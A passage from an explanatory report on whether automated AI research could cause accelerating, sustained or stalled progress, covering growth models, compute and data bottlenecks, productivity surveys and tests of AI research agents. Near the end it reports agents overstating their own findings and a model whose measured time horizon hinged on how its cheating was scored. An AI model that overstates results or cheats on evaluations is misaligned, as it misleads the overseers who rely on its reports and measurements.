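The number of times A doubles each year is the clearest way to tell these kinds of progress apart. The table compares linear progress, sustained progress and weak acceleration (p = 1.1). In all three cases, A doubles in the first year.

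| Year | Linear | Sustained | Weak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1 | 1.26 |
| A after four years | 5 | 16 | 23 |

If researchers can measure yearly growth to within about 20%, they can tell linear progress from sustained progress in the second year, but they can't tell a weak acceleration from sustained progress until the fourth.

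Data on inputs could settle the matter sooner. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* recommends comparing the pace of improvement with the growth of research spending. Progress that continues only because spending grows exponentially is evidence against an explosion. If effort doubles every year but each doubling brings fewer doublings of A than the last, progress is heading towards the linear path.

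Detecting acceleration requires comparing A with outside inputs (staff and chips) rather than with total research effort. Total effort includes AI labour, so when better AI speeds up research, effort and A accelerate together and the ratio between them may not change. The evidence of acceleration would be A growing faster each year while the growth of outside inputs stays constant or slows.

Pausing hiring and chip purchases would be the most informative test. In the worked example with p at 0.2, A would grow by 74% in the first year of the pause and 46% in the second. If p were 1, A would keep doubling every year, and if p were 1.1, growth would continue to speed up.

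## Stalled progress

Qureshi examines three arguments that recursive self-improvement would not carry AI very far. The first is that each step will be harder than enthusiasts expect because their forecasts leave out practical requirements. The second is that each step will be harder than the one before, as easy ideas run out and the need for chips and electricity grows. The third is that inputs such as algorithms might improve a lot while capability improves only a little.

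None of these constraints is enough to stall progress. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, k is smaller if steps are harder than expected, and p is smaller if steps keep getting harder. But A keeps growing at any constant p, so capability would keep growing even if it rose only with the square root of A. Qureshi adds that people who expect rapid progress sometimes include these constraints in their models and still expect rapid progress.

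Progress stalls only if AI researchers run out of something they can't replace by working harder. The main candidates are computing power, data, money, electricity and political consent.

### Computing power for experiments

If the stock of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers help only to the extent that thinking can replace experiments, for example by letting researchers choose better ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this substitution in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

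Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing power. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, and progress accelerates when the returns to research exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of people could then have set off explosive progress without AI.

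The height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ. In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill cited a news report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, which makes computing 59% of the total. If these shares reflect what each input contributes, the standard formula gives the maximum gain from unlimited AI labour on the same chips.

| σ | Largest possible rise in research effort |
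|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.8 | 8.4-fold |
| 0.9 | about 120-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI making the same point. How long a software-only acceleration could last depends on this number, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of it. The formula may also fail over such a wide range. With σ at 0.5, it implies that unlimited computing power would have made OpenAI's 2024 staff only 2.4 times as productive, which is hard to believe.

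Even a hard ceiling on research effort isn't a stall in the strict sense, since A still grows when effort is fixed.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies had responded as chips became cheaper. A company that minimises its costs buys more computing per researcher when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, and the size of the response reveals σ:

ln(computing per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

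One study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. It estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, at 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power.

Their other version counts experiments instead of raw computing. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, so useful experiments may have to grow with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each company's research computing by the computing it used for training to get the number of full-size experiments it could run. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

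The versions disagree because computing became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. Over the decade, wages shrank as a share of research costs and computing grew. If the price of computing was falling, this shift suggests that companies could readily replace staff with computing. If the price of an experiment was rising faster than wages, it suggests that companies had to keep buying experiments regardless of the price.

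Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which undermines the second estimate in particular. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

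The review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed. On the limited data available, a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. AI might also get better at predicting large-scale results from small runs. If this skill, which Whitfill and Wu hold constant, kept improving, the same chips would support more and more useful experiments.

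Other models don't settle the matter. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so AI research could meet both of its conditions for lasting acceleration and still run short of experiments. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* replaces the substitution formula with an equation like Jones's, but nobody can yet measure its most important unknown. Writing for Forethought, Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power and months-long training runs would slow progress, but they find plausible workarounds for both. Whitfill raises the possibility that σ starts above 1 and falls below it as research grows, in which case progress would accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

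### Algorithms that need larger training runs

A laboratory running many experiments could still stall if its better algorithms helped only in larger training runs. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

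They tested a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They removed or replaced its modern components one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

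Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a low level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extended to the scale of notable models in 2023, their results imply a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for 352-fold of this, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain, measured in doublings.

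Someone who had stayed with small training runs would have gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the improvement at the smallest scales was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

These findings also complicate the use of a single number, A, for algorithmic efficiency. In a series of transformers of one modern design, each trained with more computing than the last, efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at about twice that of ordinary transformers. A laboratory could therefore report exponential growth in A relative to an old method even if it had found nothing new.

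The extrapolation is long because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models. It is good evidence that some past gains depended on scale, but weaker evidence about the methods laboratories now rely on.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what such dependence would do to recursive self-improvement:

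C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose a laboratory has T fixed at 100 while its AI researchers keep improving the algorithms.

| A | T | C |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 40,000 |

Capability rises with A until A reaches 100, then stays at T², or 10,000. The feedback loop through capability also stops there, because better algorithms no longer produce better AI researchers. In the last row, the laboratory doubles its training compute and capability quadruples, because the larger run can use algorithms that the smaller one could not. The stall is permanent if the laboratory's chips stay fixed, but new chips would end it with a jump in capability.

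Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their computing power was growing, which gave them little reason to look for methods that would be useful only if it stopped growing. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. We can't tell from the historical record whether such a search would succeed, because we would expect small gains at small scale both if such methods don't exist and if the leading companies never looked hard for them.

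### Slower growth in computing power

Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips, but they may buy them more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how that would affect METR's time horizon.

Their model assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, but with experimental computing as the only research input. In the long run, A then grows at λ/β times the rate at which computing grows, which gives

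growth rate of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing

where e is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45, and an outside estimate puts λ/β at 0.95. Each 1% of growth in computing therefore adds about 0.9% to the time horizon, directly and through better algorithms. If computing grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Adding human researchers to the equation makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

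As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the training compute differs. The time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, as the model predicts, with some sign of levelling off at the top.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending plans, as the press reported them in September 2025. In those plans, computing grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off in the data is real, the delays grow.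 For example, AI that completes week-long tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

The dates are doubtful because they extend a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, but the horizon has grown faster since 2024. The model also rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, because its research equation leaves out AI labour. The delays are therefore those that a slowdown in computing would cause if recursive self-improvement did nothing to make up for it.

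In this model, if computing stopped growing, the time horizon would still lengthen, but its growth rate would fall towards zero.

### Data

Data is a different kind of limit, because more chips don't automatically supply it. AI can already produce some of its own. In mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding it, a model can write many problems, try to solve them, and train on the solutions that pass. The dispute is over whether AI can also produce useful data for skills that are harder to check.

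*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, sets out both sides. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that no dataset contains much of what AI research requires, such as judgement about experiments or the skill of running enormous computing clusters. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, Reed thinks that collecting enough recordings would take months, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that such delays would lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

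Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI laboratories, reports a similar shortage today. To teach models to resist malicious instructions, the company needs experts in attacking models, but it can find few to hire. He warns that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

Tom Davidson replies that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than a self-driving car needs. Much more efficient learning is therefore possible, and automated researchers might discover how. A model that learned this way would need only a little real-world data in each new field. AI companies also spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to supply what they need.

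The teenager example shows that an efficient learner can exist, but not how long it would take to build one. Reed suspects that automated researchers will be worst at inventing new approaches of this kind. Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mostly about timing. One expects the necessary discoveries within months of automating AI research, and the other thinks they could take five years, 20 years or longer. On either view, a shortage of data causes a pause.

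The shortage also varies by field. Agents that work on AI research can make a change, run it and immediately see whether it helped, so they generate their own data. Law, medicine and factory work offer fewer such tests. A could therefore keep rising while broad capabilities level off.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between types of data. Better filtering of the text used in the first stage of training probably gives a one-time gain, but laboratories can keep producing data for the later stages, perhaps with help from AI.

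### Money, electricity and politics

Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI development could "run out of GDP", meaning the economy couldn't grow fast enough to pay for it. Genewein and colleagues estimate 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware investment. At that rate, a budget of $100 billion a year would reach about $24 trillion in six years, most of the present output of the United States. Growth in investment must slow well before then unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

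Hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year on the same estimates, so if investment stopped growing, computing would still grow at that rate, down from 3.75-fold a year. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double about every 23 months. Progress would still be exponential, but less than a third as fast.

A sudden loss of funding could do more damage. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund their spending largely through outside investment, which depends on what investors expect. If progress disappointed investors, companies would have less to spend on chips and data, and progress would slow further, reversing the financial loop that speeds up AI development in good times.

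Electricity imposes a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even if chips became 1.5 times as energy-efficient each year, their power use would more than double annually and rise about fiftyfold in five years. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so the supply could fall behind. A shortage would hold computing at the level the grid could support, but each new power station or more efficient chip would raise that level.

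Political resistance is already stopping some data centre construction. According to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. These figures don't measure the loss in total computing power, since a company that loses one site can often build on another. Resistance matters more if it spreads to most suitable sites or becomes national law.

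Governments can also restrict AI directly. Cunningham and colleagues think the Trump administration's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos, after an earlier hands-off approach, is a reason to take political barriers more seriously. Even minor obstacles to releasing a model reduce the revenue that pays for the next one. Unusually, political limits could stop progress even when every technical condition for acceleration holds. They are also the easiest limits to reverse, and a government that fears a rival's progress has a strong motive to lift them.

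### Where progress stalls, and for how long

The consequences of a stall depend on whether AI has already crossed the threshold for transformative AI. For example, if capability levels off at twice what it was when recursive self-improvement began, it passes a threshold at 1.5 times that starting level but never reaches one at three times. Society has useful but not transformative AI if progress stalls below the threshold, while a stall above it still lets the transformation go ahead and gives people more time to adapt before more powerful AI arrives.

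Even weak feedback can determine whether AI becomes transformative before progress stalls. In the simulations of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress gets harder as AI advances, which eventually ends any self-sustaining acceleration. Feedback too weak to sustain itself still makes AI reach human level, and then superintelligence, sooner. A short period of self-sustaining acceleration leaves a lasting lead after it ends. With strong feedback, AI reaches human level after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. The thresholds for these levels are only illustrative, but the simulations show that AI can become transformative even if progress eventually stalls.

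The length of a stall depends on its cause. A physical limit that would end an explosion is permanent. Shortages of chips, data, money or electricity last until someone supplies more or finds a way to use less. In several of Qureshi's scenarios, progress slows as scaling runs into problems, then recovers through new investment, AI's own research or a new type of system.

History gives some support to the idea that progress could pause. Much of the measured gain came from the switch to transformers, so Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress consists of long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. Laboratories that automated only the refinements could run out of them and then wait years for the next change of architecture.

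Limited computing power could make that wait longer. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention whose benefits grow with scale may show little benefit in a small test, and might even perform worse than the method it should replace. A laboratory without enough computing power for large experiments could then discard the idea that would have ended the stall.

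## Evidence on which shape is under way

Progress in A accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to A. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated these quantities using the best numbers they could find. They concluded that the feedback is probably still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

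### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year.

The next step needs a measure of capability in proportional units. The ECI is logarithmic, so they use e^ECI, on which each extra ECI point multiplies capability by about 2.7. In Epoch AI's data, 1% more training compute goes with about 6.5% more capability on this scale, and they assume that 1% more algorithmic efficiency does the same. (Another scale would change this number, but the response of research effort to capability would change in the opposite direction and cancel it out.)

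With these values, the condition becomes

1 × 6.5 × response of research effort to capability > 1

The response must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by about 15%.

Nobody has measured this response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from what staff say. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released with the coding tool Claude Code in February 2025. Studies at that time had not established that AI sped up engineering. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude as without AI. A fourfold gain spread evenly over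 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). The strength of the loop is then 6.5 × 0.087, or 0.56. For it to reach 1, the researchers would have had to become about twelve times as productive.

A strength of 0.56 would still cause a large, one-time increase in the pace of progress. If it stayed there while the numbers of people and chips kept growing at their old rates, A would eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as fast as without the feedback. It would rise about twelvefold every year instead of tripling.

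### How far the result could move

In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The table shows how changing one input alone affects the strength of the loop.

| Change | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| A grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| A grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 0.38 |
| Response of capability to A is 4.6 | 0.40 |
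| Response of capability to A is 7.7 | 0.67 |
| Staff are twice as productive with AI | 0.28 |

The growth of A matters most. The threefold figure covers only the first stage of training. Gundlach and colleagues' work implies the 2.5-fold figure for that stage at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold yearly growth for the whole training process, which would raise the returns to research to 2.1 and reverse their conclusion. But if AI labour caused some of that growth, research effort was also growing faster, and the returns are lower than 2.1.

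Leaving out AI labour biases the result in the opposite direction. If AI does much of the research, research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, and the calibration overstates the returns. The fivefold figure in the table is only an illustration, because no laboratory publishes what it spends on AI labour.

How capability responds to A is better known, but Ho and colleagues' estimates of a similar slope ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across model families. Applying the same proportional spread to 6.5 gives a range of roughly 4.6 to 7.7. The 6.5 figure would also be too high if better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs.

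The fourfold gain in productivity is almost certainly too high an estimate of the gain in research. Staff may overestimate it, and it measures only their output, which is one input to research. The fourfold figure is also for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview has the higher ECI score, the gain per point is less than 9%.

The 9% is also an average, while acceleration depends on the gain from the latest models. If the first ten points raised productivity by half and the last six raised it to four times its original level, each of the last six would have been worth about 16%, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

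They also suggest a way to estimate the response of research effort to capability without asking anyone. Older data imply that improving a model by one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. If laboratories spend their money well, the response equals this percentage times AI labour's share of research spending. For the response to reach 0.15, AI labour would have to make up between half and all of the research budget.

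The share of OpenAI's research computing used for AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months, which gives some idea of how far away the threshold is. A share can't exceed 100%, so it was at most 1% before the rise. If it was 0.1%, it's now 10% of research computing and a smaller part of the whole budget. At that level the feedback would be well short of the threshold, but it no longer would be after another tenfold rise, which would bring the share to 100%.

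### Returns to software research

In a 2025 study for Forethought, Eth and Davidson estimated the returns to research in more detail. They calculated the returns by dividing the time it takes the number of researchers to double by the time it takes the efficiency of AI software to double.

Efficiency has improved much faster in some fields than in others. Training an image recognition system became twice as efficient every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while training a system to play Go became twice as efficient every 4 months. For language models, one analysis found that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Another found that the cost of running a model of a given ability had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. The 8-month figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and the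 3.6-month figure includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of 6 months.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the number of staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year. Combining that range with the doubling times for language models gives these returns.

| Doubling time of efficiency | Returns if staff double every year | Returns if staff triple every year |
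|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Eth and Davidson concluded that the returns probably exceed 1, enough for a software-only explosion. The values in the table span roughly the range of 0.4 to 3.6 that Davidson and Houlden later used in their simulations.

These figures may be too low because they count only gains in efficiency. Eth and Davidson think that new abilities, such as following instructions in a conversation, may have contributed more to recent progress than doing old tasks with less computing power. But the calculation attributes progress entirely to researchers, even though it also required many more chips for experiments. In a software-only explosion the number of chips wouldn't grow, and the returns to labour alone would be lower than the table shows.

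### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a measure the public can track. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

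Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The index therefore relies on Claude models to judge Claude's work. It can also rise abruptly, because a modest improvement that moves many tasks from level 3 to level 4 produces a large increase in the work counted as led by Claude.

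The index doesn't convert directly into speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, and AI had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But AI also speeds up the work it shares with people. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time that month.

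Outsiders can't fully check such judgements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, notes that the company's case relies substantially on unpublished evidence. Google DeepMind has assessed its own model, Gemini 4 Argon, more cautiously. The model's documentation lists the company's thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

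A broader survey found smaller gains than Anthropic's poll. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of the work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The answers differ partly because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small project.

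On one of the value questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. That is a 54% rise in the first year and an expected 25% rise in the second. If they're right, AI's contribution will keep growing, but more slowly.

METR has several reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as respondents reported. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who know its research on how people misjudge the effect of AI on their work, reported the smallest gains of any group. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

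A follow-up experiment gave less clear results. Dubach, in an article on AI coding tools, reports that task times fell by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, though neither result rules out a slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. METR thinks shorter and better-paid experiments might reduce this problem.

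### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer implies for research. The simplest version treats research output as a product:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is a half and AI helps only with code, a researcher who produces eight times as much code is √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

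Amdahl's law gave a speedup of only 1.8 times, because it assumes fixed proportions of code and other work. Kwa points out that this assumption can't be right if the amount of code really grew eightfold. In fixed proportions, it could at most have doubled, since even infinitely fast coding would free only the half of researchers' time that they spent on code.

Kwa's estimate of the gain stays between 2.75 and 2.91 times whether other work is a poor or a good substitute for code. If it is a poor substitute, an eightfold rise in output means that coding became about 23 times as fast, which freed a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, researchers moved towards coding, and an hour of coding became only about five times as productive.

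The quality of the code matters more. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is similarly padded, by a factor of about 1.8, its useful output has risen 4.4-fold. That rise implies about a twofold gain for researchers in a version of Kwa's model where AI helps less with the most important code. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. After allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is a 2.5-fold gain.

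The pace of research also depends on chips. Kwa uses an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that progress rises with the 0.55 power of labour when computing stays the same. A 2.5-fold gain for researchers then makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires about a 3.5-fold gain. Replacing the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration with 1.7 cuts the strength of the loop from 0.56 to about 0.2. The growth rate of A then eventually rises 1.25-fold instead of 2.3-fold.

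Counts of code have since become an even less credible measure of progress. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. By Kwa's formulas, a 45-fold rise would mean research was almost three times as fast, but Anthropic's own estimate in the middle of that quarter was less than twice as fast.

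Still, the estimates have been rising. In April 2026 Anthropic described AI's effect as "well short of" a doubling of its pace of progress. Kwa wrote in July that a doubling could come within the next year or so, and METR's November estimate was that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

### Testing AI as a researcher

AI agents do best when someone else has defined success. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.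 The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

In a harder test, agents must discover a method as good as one that people recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's first attempt at this. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had to find their own improvement without having seen the human method, and could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated what they had found.

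This is a single problem, and the researchers who invented the human method were not a random sample, because papers that get noticed describe ideas that worked. A typical researcher given the same few days might also have fallen well short.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks with no fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The agent was asked to write a publishable paper, and the original researchers graded the result as conference reviewers would.

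The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed hypotheses close to those of the human researchers, then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction after that. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

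The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. But the weaknesses match Anthropic's findings on choosing the next step in a research session, and they fit the apple-picking model, in which quick gains soon run out. Newer models may do better. By Anthropic's measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks from the company's staff rose by 50 percentage points in the six months to May 2026, to 76%.

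### Have the capability trends steepened?

The trend in each of the two main measures of capability has steepened once. The ECI's trend steepened in April 2024. METR's time horizon used to double every seven months and, according to Anthropic, has more recently doubled about every four.

Research done by AI is unlikely to have caused either change. Claude still wrote very little of Anthropic's code when the ECI bent upwards, and reasoning models are a better explanation. If AI's own research is speeding up progress, we should see another bend in 2025 or later.

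The time horizon of the best AI models shows little sign of a change in pace. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists the longest horizons as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. These are yearly rises of 8-fold, 10-fold and 9-fold, which is consistent with sustained progress. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in early 2026.

After that the measure stopped working. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended on how METR scored cheating. It was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those attempts and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Doubling every four months from Opus 4.6 would have produced a horizon of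 roughly a day. So the same model could be evidence of a stall or of an explosion, depending on the scoring rule, and METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

The ECI should last longer, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks. Scores rose 20 points in the 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and 16 points in the little over a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. These scores show no sign of a second bend, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

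### What forecasters expected

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study in which it asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report a median answer of 20% from the experts and 8% from the superforecasters.

Tripling the growth rate is a demanding standard, because effective compute that had been growing tenfold a year would have to grow a thousandfold a year. The forecasts also predate nearly all the evidence from inside the laboratories. A doubling of progress at one company would be a substantial step toward tripling, but the question was about effective compute, which also depends on how quickly the supply of chips grows.

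### Which shapes the evidence can separate

The capability trends are good evidence against linear or stalled progress up to early 2026, because the yearly multiple wasn't shrinking. They don't rule out a later stall. The same trends could also come from either sustained progress or a jump in pace that coincided with slower growth in staff or chips.

Data on productivity and automation help with that problem, since they show how much AI contributes even when the overall pace hasn't changed. But we would expect productivity to rise both halfway through a jump and at the start of an explosion. If the share of a laboratory's work led by AI rises from 1% to 26%, it could still level off at 80%.

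Tests of AI agents as researchers give some evidence about where a jump in AI capabilities would stop. As long as agents can't choose good questions or abandon bad ideas, people have to do that work, which limits how large the jump can be. The tests are less useful for ruling out an explosion, because each one measures a particular model, and an explosion depends on how quickly the next models improve.

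Only the calibration addresses self-sustaining acceleration directly, and it applies only to the present level of A. For now it favours a jump in pace over an explosion, but a plausible change in one input reverses that result. The forecasts do little to distinguish the two, because a tripled growth rate could come from either.

Laboratories already hold much of the data that would help identify which shape is under way. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those figures for several successive models, researchers could recalculate the threshold and check whether the gain in research productivity per ECI point was still below it.

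## Which shapes bring transformative AI within ten years, and how much the threshold matters

Qureshi's report for Convergence Analysis argues that exponential or faster growth is "probably not necessary" to reach transformative AI on a short timeline. A one-time increase in the pace of progress might be enough, and so might the present pace. Whether that is right depends mostly on how far current AI is from being transformative.

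### Four questions and three scenarios

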